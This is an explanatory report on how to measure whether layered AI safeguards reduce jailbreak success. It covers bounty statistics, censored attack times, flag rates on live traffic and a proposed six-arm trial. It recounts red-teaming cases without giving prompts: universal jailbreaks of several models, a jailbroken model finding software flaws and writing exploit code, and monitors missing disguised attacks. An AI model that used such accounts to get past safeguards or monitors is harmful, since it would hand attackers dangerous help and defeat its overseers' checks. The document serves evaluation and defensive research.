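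For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It also raised the top reward and gave participants the old questions with their rubrics. These last two changes should have helped attackers, so the production system may have improved more than the counts suggest. Other changes could have lowered the rate without making the system any stronger:

- **Smaller rewards for partial success.** A strategy that answers six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but participants had less reason to finish and report one after Anthropic cut the payment for it.
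- **Free queries.** Participants no longer used up credits with each query. They may have sent more casual ones, which increase the number of queries without making a discovery much more likely.
- **The filter on participants.** To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A classifier that refuses more often pushes more users over that line, which adds queries and lowers the rate.

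A query count also doesn't measure how much effort went into each query. Participants sent the production system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. At that speed, many must have been automated or small variations on earlier queries, which are a much weaker test than the same number of new ideas.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat every query as an independent chance of success. A person who finds one vulnerability may find several more by modifying it, and a few people usually produce most of the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study, a small minority of the 324 paid red-teamers produced the overwhelming majority of the attacks, and some people were much better at it than others. If the 13 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's oldest system came from only four independent ideas, the interval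 should run from about 0.25 to 2.5 times the measured rate, compared with about 0.5 to 1.7 times in the table. Developers could address this by publishing how many people found the vulnerabilities and how many queries each person sent.

### When a bounty finds no universal jailbreak

No participant found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that got answers to all eight questions, on the production system, even when answers needed only half the unprotected model's score to count. Participants had found four such strategies for the oldest system. If both systems were equally weak, the chance of finding all four in the oldest one would be 0.778^4, or 37%. Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

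Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system sent 569,000 queries and found no strategy that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore shows only that its participants did not find such a jailbreak with the time, tools and rewards they had.

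A bounty in which no one succeeds can still help estimate the minimum average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate and none appears in *T* hours, the average time to find one is probably more than *T*/3 hours. (If the average were exactly *T*/3, the chance of finding none would be e^−3, or 5%.) For the prototype in the 2024 bounty, 3,000 hours without a success suggests an average of at least 1,000 hours per universal jailbreak. For the production system, 1,736 hours suggests at least 580. Both estimates apply only to people like the participants, with similar tools and incentives. A better-equipped group may need far less time, which may have been true of the experts who broke the two-stage system.

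Automated tools can quickly make such a limit obsolete. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers now automate their own searches too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, alongside work by human experts and outside testers. GPU hours don't convert to hours of skilled human work at a fixed rate.

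### Time to first success

**Time to first success** is how long an attacker works before a jailbreak succeeds. It is easier to relate to a real threat than a success rate per thousand queries, because it indicates whether an attacker would need an afternoon or a month. However, "time" can mean several different things here.

The person who found the production system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. All participants, including those who failed, spent 1,736 hours in total. An attacker starting today doesn't know whether they will succeed, so 30 hours underestimates the time they should expect to spend.

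Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. If discoveries take 30 hours on average and arise at a constant rate, the expected minimum is 30 hours for a system with one discovered vulnerability and about 2.3 hours for a system with 13. The production system's mean discovery time was 30 hours, which is worse than the two-stage system's 33 hours and the exchange classifier's still longer mean. Neither the minimum nor the mean includes the time of people who found nothing.

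Statisticians call an attempt that ends without a success **censored**. The attacker's time to success is unknown, but it is longer than the time they spent. This invented example shows how much the censored attempts matter:

| Red-teamer | Hours worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Success |
| B | 20 | Gave up |
| C | 30 | Success |
| D | 40 | Gave up |
| E | 50 | Gave up |

The two people who broke the system took 20 hours on average, but the whole group worked for 150 hours, or 75 hours per success. Leaving out the time spent by people who failed makes the system look almost four times easier to break.

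The **Kaplan–Meier method** estimates the share of attackers who would still not have succeeded after any given time, without assuming a constant success rate. At 10 hours, one of five people succeeds, leaving 80% without a success. B gives up at 20 hours, so three people are still working when C succeeds at 30 hours. Two thirds of them remain unsuccessful, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. This means an estimated 47% of attackers would succeed within 30 hours. The table doesn't show when half would succeed, because nobody succeeded after 30 hours.

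The method assumes that people who give up would have done as well as those who continue. In a bounty, people probably give up because they are making no progress, so the estimate may exaggerate how many would eventually succeed. Organizers can reduce this problem by paying everyone to work for a fixed number of hours.

Costs can also be censored. FAR.AI failed to break two models, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* can give only lower limits on the cost of breaking them.

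### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests leading AI models, often before release. Its expert red-teamers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they had found one in every system tested. The report measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find such a jailbreak.

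| System and type of request | Expert time | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Publicly known; worked on 98% of requests |
| Leading model released six months later, biological misuse | More than 7 hours | New and complex; worked on 89% of requests |

Jailbreaking the second model took about 40 times as long. The institute attributes such gains to extra layers of safeguards and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

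The strength of safeguards varied as much between systems and subjects as over time. On one model, an expert needed 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for another kind of request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak, while a well-defended closed model took 5 hours. Of two recent models from different companies, one took at least ten times as long as the other for the same kind of request.

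These differences are large, but each search time seems to come from a single successful search. If the chance of success per hour were constant, two equally strong systems would show a 40-fold gap in a given direction about 2% of the time and a tenfold gap about 9% of the time. The 40-fold difference is therefore unlikely to be luck alone, but this is less certain for a tenfold difference. Testers could find out by having several experts attack each system separately.

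The 10-minute figure also leaves out the time someone spent discovering the public vulnerability. It is right for an attacker who can look up the technique, but it isn't comparable with the seven-hour figure, which includes the time spent inventing a new attack. If someone publishes the new attack and the company doesn't fix the vulnerability, the second model may also be jailbroken in minutes.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips in about six hours. This is close to the seven hours in the earlier report, but that test concerned biological misuse and required a universal jailbreak. The newspaper doesn't specify how many requests the new attack worked on. The team also used a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts to another system, and expert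 hours alone understate the effort behind that kind of attack.

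## Evidence from deployed systems

Bounty participants and red-teamers stand in for real attackers. Once a model is released to the public, real attackers can use it too, and the developer can record how the safeguards respond to all users.

### Flag rates on live traffic

The simplest measurement is the **flag rate**, the share of queries that a system marks as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for Anthropic's production system in a **shadow deployment**, a trial in which a new system scores live traffic without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The researchers compare this rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's system from early 2025.

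The new design accounts for only part of that fall. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the reduction about a third rather than 87%. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.38% was also calculated per conversation rather than per query, as the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations). A conversation can contain many queries and counts as refused if any one is flagged, so rates per conversation tend to be higher.

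A flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms. If *a* is the share of queries that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the system flags and *f* the share of harmless queries that it flags, then

flag rate = *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A system's flag rate alone doesn't show whether it catches attacks. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, a system that catches every attack and flags 0.04% of harmless queries has a flag rate of about 0.05%, the same as a system that misses every attack and flags 0.05% of harmless queries.

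For the same reason, a change in the number of blocks is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The increase may include both attacks that used to succeed and harmless work that used to go through. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

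Users in a shadow deployment never see a refusal from the new system, so attackers have no reason to disguise their requests differently, nor harmless users to rephrase theirs. Both groups may behave differently once the system starts blocking, which can change the flag rate.

### Successes that nobody detects

A developer cannot calculate an attack success rate on live traffic because it knows neither the number of successful jailbreaks nor the number of attempts. A jailbreak that gets past every layer looks like an ordinary exchange in the logs, and so does a failed attempt that is disguised well enough.

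The number of jailbreaks a developer detects can fall while the true number rises. In this invented example, someone shares a new technique at the end of January that disguises the model's answer as well as the question. It works more often than older techniques, and monitoring is less likely to detect it.

| | January | February | Does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted jailbreaks | 10,000 | 8,000 | No |
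| Successful jailbreaks | 200 | 400 | No |
| Share of successes that monitoring detects | 50% | 15% | No |
| Detected successes | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 5% | No |

A developer could truthfully report 40% fewer detected jailbreaks in a month when the real number doubled. Conversely, if the developer improves its monitoring, it may detect more jailbreaks even as fewer succeed.

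Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic would help only if undetected jailbreaks were fairly common. If one exchange in a million is an undetected jailbreak, a sample of 100,000 will contain none about 90% of the time.

Another way to estimate the total number of jailbreaks is to compare two lists found in different ways, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose that in February outsiders reported 20 successful jailbreaks, and the developer's monitoring had caught 5 of them. If monitoring catches a quarter of all jailbreaks, the 60 it detected imply a total of 240. That is closer than 60 to the true total of 400, but still well below it, because crude jailbreaks are easier both for monitoring to catch and for outsiders to find, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

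Developers can also test their monitors on cases they already know to be harmful. OpenAI reports that its real-time monitors for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in one such test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It built the set from borderline production traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. The set is unlikely to include jailbreaks that nobody at the company had noticed or imagined, so the monitors could catch a much smaller share of all real attacks.

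OpenAI also uses live traffic to forecast how often a new model will break its content rules. It takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaces the last answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol and has an automated grader check the result. This method predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 of the new model's answers would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the simulated and real results typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

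The simulation works well for common violations by ordinary users, but less well for jailbreaks. Its prompts come from people who were talking to the old model, so they don't show how users would adapt to the new one. It also includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime may well turn that setting off. Finally, it forecasts what the model itself will write, before classifiers and other safeguards are applied.

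### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

In June 2026, a leading model was taken off the market because of a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

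After learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed both models under export controls on 12 June. It cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

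Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Its post gives no sample size, test procedure or success rate for the technique before the change, so readers can't calculate the reduction or judge how reliable the 99% figure is. A tester would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that a classifier stops more than 99% of such attempts.

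The figure is Anthropic's own. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers both versions, so it does not show how much the new classifier added. FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, does not show this either, because Timm and colleagues ran it in the week of 13 July, after the model's return, and did not test the June version.

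The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The benefit of the change is uncertain too.

### How serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. It tested weaker models on the same vulnerabilities, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also find them. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concludes that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do only routine defensive work, which the classifiers would have blocked only because of their safety margin.

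The government saw the models' cybersecurity abilities as a national security risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block the kind of vulnerability search that the jailbreak allowed. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, cite the case to show why limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, although they call this jailbreak "alleged".

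The two sides can agree on what Fable 5 produced and still disagree about what the technique could have produced. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about other targets. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so it matters most whether the technique would have worked on a flaw that only this model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but a test on flaws that weaker models can also find can't show whether it could.

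Anthropic's goal for its classifiers makes this harder. In its July post, Anthropic explains that it wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but not all vulnerability searches. The same request to check a program for flaws should therefore be blocked or allowed depending on how well hidden the flaws are. Testers could get closer to an answer by running Amazon's technique on software with known flaws that are increasingly hard to find, including some that weaker models always miss.

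### Jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in its static test, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found several before that test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Four private red-teaming organisations begin testing |
| Before 9 July | The AI Security Institute finds universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its tests |
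| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview at the government's request |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases the model generally |
| Week of 13 July | FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak |
| 6 August | OpenAI releases a new version under the same name in ChatGPT |

The institute's testers had much more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and how the classifiers labeled each attempt in real time. They often developed a jailbreak within hours. Some of their jailbreaks let the target model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability.

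OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that the institute had reported by launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI's later result doesn't show that the fixes worked, because FAR.AI ran its own list of attacks rather than the institute's. It also scored only written answers to chat messages, while the institute could adapt its attacks and test longer tasks. A model with unchanged safeguards could well resist FAR.AI's attacks but not the institute's.

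On 3 August, Gleave and Barton-Cooper mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They didn't say who found it or when. It may be one of those the institute found before launch, so it isn't clear evidence of a new failure after FAR.AI's test.

According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

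### Before and after a patch

OpenAI publishes more detail about one jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best its automated search had found. It measured the jailbreak's success on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps.

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, as a measure of the model's ability | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
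| Jailbreak, with the safeguards of the initial internal tests | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further changes to the safeguards | 0% |

This is a rare published comparison of a leading model with its safeguards on and off. For this attack, the success rate fell from 83% without safeguards to 10% with them, a relative reduction of 88%. The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so nearly all of the drop must come from the safeguards.

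The drop from 10% to zero is weaker evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI used what it had learned from this jailbreak to improve the safeguards. Someone who searched again against the improved safeguards might find a jailbreak that reaches 10% or more. To measure the patch's wider effect, OpenAI could repeat the whole search with the same computing budget and report the best new jailbreak.

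### How measurements go out of date

A measured jailbreak success rate applies to a particular system on a particular date. It can overstate the current rate after a patch blocks known attacks, or understate it after someone publishes a new technique, and these effects don't cancel out predictably.

Models also change quickly. FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. Two weeks later, only the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro still described a company's latest model. The other three companies had newer models available, so Timm and colleagues tested again.

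A model can change while keeping the same name. Since 6 August, OpenAI has used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while keeping the July version in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. FAR.AI tested the model in July, before the new version existed. Applying FAR.AI's result to ChatGPT in September therefore requires assuming that the two versions are equally robust.

A new model can make an unchanged safeguard less effective. Probes rely on activation patterns that differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Test results for one model's classifiers don't carry over to the next.

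Developers can also change the safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback, and that it may add uses to its prohibited list or remove them. Changing a classifier's threshold changes which attacks get through. If a developer removes a use from the prohibited list, answers that help with that use no longer count as successful attacks, so the measured success rate can fall even if the model gives the same answers.

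Two people may also face different safeguards on the same day. OpenAI can move an account that triggers too many warnings to stricter blocking, and it lets verified security professionals do more than other users. A jailbreak success rate measured through a tester's account may therefore be too low for one user and too high for another.

A jailbreak success rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable successor, because each successful attack gives the attacker more help. A decision based on that rate can therefore be out of date even if the rate is still correct.

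### What disclosure programmes add

Disclosure programmes let outsiders report jailbreaks that they find in a deployed system. They can reveal successes that a developer's monitoring missed.

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a dedicated route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without such an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

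Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also point out that the feedback forms leave no room to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

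The number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of how often attacks succeed. It depends on how many people look for jailbreaks, what they earn for reporting them and whether they trust the developer, and it excludes failed attempts. A company that opens a reporting programme may receive more reports than one that ignores emails about jailbreaks, even if the first company's safeguards are much stronger. People who want to use or sell a jailbreak have no reason to report it.

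Because of non-disclosure agreements, outsiders often can't tell whether a programme has found nothing or its participants aren't allowed to talk. Developers also grade jailbreak reports themselves. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to grade them instead, pass them on to every affected company and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each took to fix. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre.

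Time to fix would be the most useful of the proposed statistics for judging layered safeguards, because it would show how long a known jailbreak stays usable, which no test before release can measure. If the clearinghouse also recorded when each jailbreak became public, outsiders could check Anthropic's 2025 projection of how often a universal jailbreak would be available.

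## A test that would establish a reduction

Most tests that compared one model with and without safeguards used small open models or attacks fixed in advance. Tests in which skilled people attacked a leading model's full set of safeguards usually had no undefended baseline. If the developer cooperates, a single test can have skilled people attack a leading model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose a developer claims its safeguards cut the jailbreak success rate from 40% to under 2%.

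### Fixing the claim in advance

Before any attack begins, the developer and the testers write down what the claim means, so that neither side can reinterpret it after seeing the results. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and the conditions under which attackers work.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
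|---|---|
| Requests | 600 different requests for help with cyberattacks, all clearly prohibited by the developer's policy |
| Attackers | Skilled people who know how every layer works but can't see the model's internals |
| System | One version of the model and of each classifier, with their thresholds and the order of the layers |
| Unit of counting | One campaign, meaning up to 100 queries aimed at one behaviour |
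| Success | At least one answer in the campaign gives the harmful help |
| False refusals | The added layers refuse at most 0.5% of ordinary conversations |

Testers need to take the most care in deciding what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends 100 queries, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Counting each query as a trial could make a sample look 100 times larger than it is.

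Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, gives an example of unclear units from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

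The testers measure false refusals on the assembled stack. If the added layers refuse 25 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate is 0.25%, with a 95% interval of 0.17% to 0.37%, and the stack is within its limit. The plan should set a separate limit for harmless security questions, which the layers will refuse more often.

### Six versions of the system

The invented stack has three layers around the model: an input classifier, a probe and an output classifier. The testers attack six versions of the system, called **arms**, as in a clinical trial.

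| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Undefended model, with refusal training only | The baseline, claimed to be 40% |
| Strongest single layer | Whether the stack beats one good safeguard |
| Full stack | The protected rate, claimed to be under 2% |
| Stack without the input classifier | What the input classifier adds |
| Stack without the probe | What the probe adds |
| Stack without the output classifier | What the output classifier adds |

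The testers choose the strongest layer in a pilot study with other behaviours and several kinds of attack. To keep the comparison fair, they adjust its threshold until it refuses as many harmless requests as the full stack does. They leave the remaining thresholds unchanged in the last three arms because they want to learn what each layer adds to the product as shipped.

Removing one layer at a time can hide the value of layers that do the same job. If the input classifier and the probe stop the same attacks, removing either one changes little, but removing both could let many more attacks succeed. A developer that wants to drop two layers has to test the stack with both removed.

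Two further checks show whether the test itself works. In the first, the testers enter the full stack twice under different labels, on a subset of behaviours, and confirm that they find no real difference between the two entries. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. In the second, the testers include a stack with a known weakness and count how many attackers find it.

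### Equal effort in every arm

Six teams, independent of the developer and of one another, carry out the attacks. Their pay doesn't depend on the result. Each team gets 40 hours and the same computing budget per arm to study the defence and develop attacks on practice behaviours. Its tools then run the campaigns on the test behaviours, adapting to the replies.

The testers divide the 600 behaviours into six blocks of 100 and give each team a different block in each arm. Every team then works on every arm, every behaviour gets one campaign per arm, and no team attacks the same behaviour twice. This prevents differences in skill between teams from being mistaken for an effect of the safeguards, and it prevents teams from reusing in one arm what they learned about a behaviour in another. The teams also take the arms in different orders, because they will learn about the layers as they go.

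Testers can easily spend more effort attacking some arms than others by accident. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a defence with the prompts from their search against the undefended model. A real attacker might do this, but it gave every defended arm more search than the baseline. In the invented test, the testers therefore also send each team's final prompts to all six arms.

The developer gives the testers a list of the attack families it used in training and tuning. The testers build a fixed set of held-out attacks from other families and run it on every arm. The main result comes from the adaptive campaigns, but anyone with access can use the fixed set to repeat part of the test.

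Graders see the request and the answer but not which arm the answer came from. The testers replace each layer's refusal message with the same neutral text, because the original wording could reveal the arm. They also check the grading separately for each arm, and count technical failures, such as timeouts, separately from failed attacks. The test plan in *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, excludes any result from the main table if more than 5% of its runs failed for technical reasons.

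### Intervals for a small success rate

The usual 95% interval for a proportion is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when successful jailbreaks are rare. With none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be above zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend the **Wilson interval**,

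(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, and the pull is stronger in small samples.

The **exact interval**, or Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and his co-authors prefer Wilson's interval because the exact interval is usually a little wider than necessary.

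| Successes in 300 trials | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 6 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 0.7% to 4.3% |

A claim such as "under 2%" sets only an upper limit, so the testers can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. With no successes in 300 independent trials, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, or 0.99%. The **rule of three** approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

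The plan should specify a one-sided or a two-sided limit in advance, because testers who chose afterwards could determine whether the stack passes. If the full stack lets through 6 of 600 campaigns, the one-sided exact limit is 1.96% and the stack passes. The two-sided Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 2.2%, so the stack fails if the plan uses that interval's upper limit.

### How many trials

**Power** is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For two arms with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials needed in each arm is roughly

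*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives 80% power with a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally strong systems.

| True success rates | Trials needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 40% and 2% | 15 |
| 10% and 2% | 135 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,820 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

A very small test would detect a fall in jailbreak success from 40% to 2%. Most of the trials are needed to compare the full stack with its strongest layer, which in a good stack may already reduce the success rate to 5% on its own. Fifteen trials would also provide almost no evidence about whether the protected rate is under 2%.

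With 600 trials, the one-sided limit stays below 2% if no more than six jailbreaks succeed. A stack with a true rate of 1% would pass about 61% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% about 97% of the time. With 300 trials, no more than one jailbreak can succeed, and the 1% stack would pass just 20% of the time. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a stack with a true rate well below 2%.

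### Repeated runs on the same behaviour

It would be cheaper to write 100 behaviours and attack each one three times in every arm. The 300 results would not be independent, though, because an easy behaviour will tend to fall every time and a hard one will tend to survive. Statisticians call such groups of related results **clusters**. With *m* results per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective number of trials is about

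*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of an undefended model, repeated runs of the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.62. With three runs per behaviour, 300 attempts must be divided by 1 + 2 × 0.62 = 2.24, which makes them equivalent to about 134 independent attempts. If none of the 300 succeeds, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the success rate instead of 1%, and the claim fails.

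Kaur warns against putting an effective number such as 134 into the exact formula, which requires a count of real, independent trials. A better method is to model how the success rate varies between behaviours. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of 1.8% for the same data and correlation. The limit depends heavily on the correlation, which the testers can hardly estimate in an arm with no successes. They can assume a high value or, better, attack more behaviours once each.

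The problem is common in AI testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that for a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Repeated runs reduce the noise from a model that answers differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, getting a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. No number of extra answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

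When each behaviour has several runs, the testers can **resample by behaviour** to calculate an interval. They draw behaviours at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and include all the runs from both arms for each behaviour drawn. They calculate the difference between the arms, repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single runs instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. The method fails if no jailbreak succeeds in either arm, because every resample then has no successes.

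The choice of behaviours adds uncertainty only when the claim extends beyond the behaviours tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A developer making a claim about only 100 listed behaviours can ignore this uncertainty. The hypothetical developer's claim covers prohibited cyberattack requests in general, so its analysis must include the uncertainty.

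### Comparing arms on the same behaviours

Because the testers try the same behaviours in every arm, they can compare two arms one behaviour at a time. Behaviours with the same result in both arms don't help to tell them apart, so McNemar's test uses only those that the attack elicits in one arm but not the other. If the arms are equally strong, each of these behaviours is just as likely to have been elicited in one arm as in the other.

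In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, 43 attempts succeeded only without the perturbation aggregator and 15 only with it. If the aggregator had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000, so its modest benefit was very unlikely to be luck.

Here are invented results for the six arms, with 600 campaigns in each. The third column gives the number of behaviours that attackers elicited only in the named arm, followed by the number elicited only against the full stack.

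| Arm | Successes (95% Wilson interval) | Behaviours that differ from the full stack | McNemar *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 240, or 40% (36.2% to 44.0%) | 234 and 0 | Below 0.000001 |
| Output classifier alone | 30, or 5% (3.5% to 7.0%) | 25 and 1 | Below 0.000001 |
| Full stack | 6, or 1% (0.5% to 2.2%) | | |
| Without the input classifier | 9, or 1.5% (0.8% to 2.8%) | 6 and 3 | 0.51 |
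| Without the probe | 15, or 2.5% (1.5% to 4.1%) | 11 and 2 | 0.022 |
| Without the output classifier | 42, or 7% (5.2% to 9.3%) | 37 and 1 | Below 0.000001 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large between two equally strong arms. With five comparisons, the chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 by luck is well above 5%. The testers therefore apply **Holm's correction**, ranking the *p*-values and multiplying the smallest by 5, the next by 4 and so on. The probe's *p*-value is the fourth smallest, so they double it to 0.045. This is just under 0.05, so it still counts as evidence that the probe helps. If they had ignored the pairing and simply compared 15 successes with 6, the corrected value would have been about 0.095.

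Pairing can also reduce the number of behaviours the test needs. If every behaviour that attackers elicit despite the full stack is also elicited with the single layer, about 250 behaviours are enough to distinguish a 5% success rate from 2%, instead of 585. The saving is smaller when the arms fail on different behaviours, so it is safer to plan for 585.

Removing the input classifier raised the success rate by 0.5 percentage points (*p* = 0.51), with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 1.5. This doesn't show that the classifier is useless, because a rise of 1.5 points would more than double the full stack's rate. To justify removing the layer, the developer would have to decide in advance how large a rise it could accept, perhaps half a point, and show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

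### The best of many attacks

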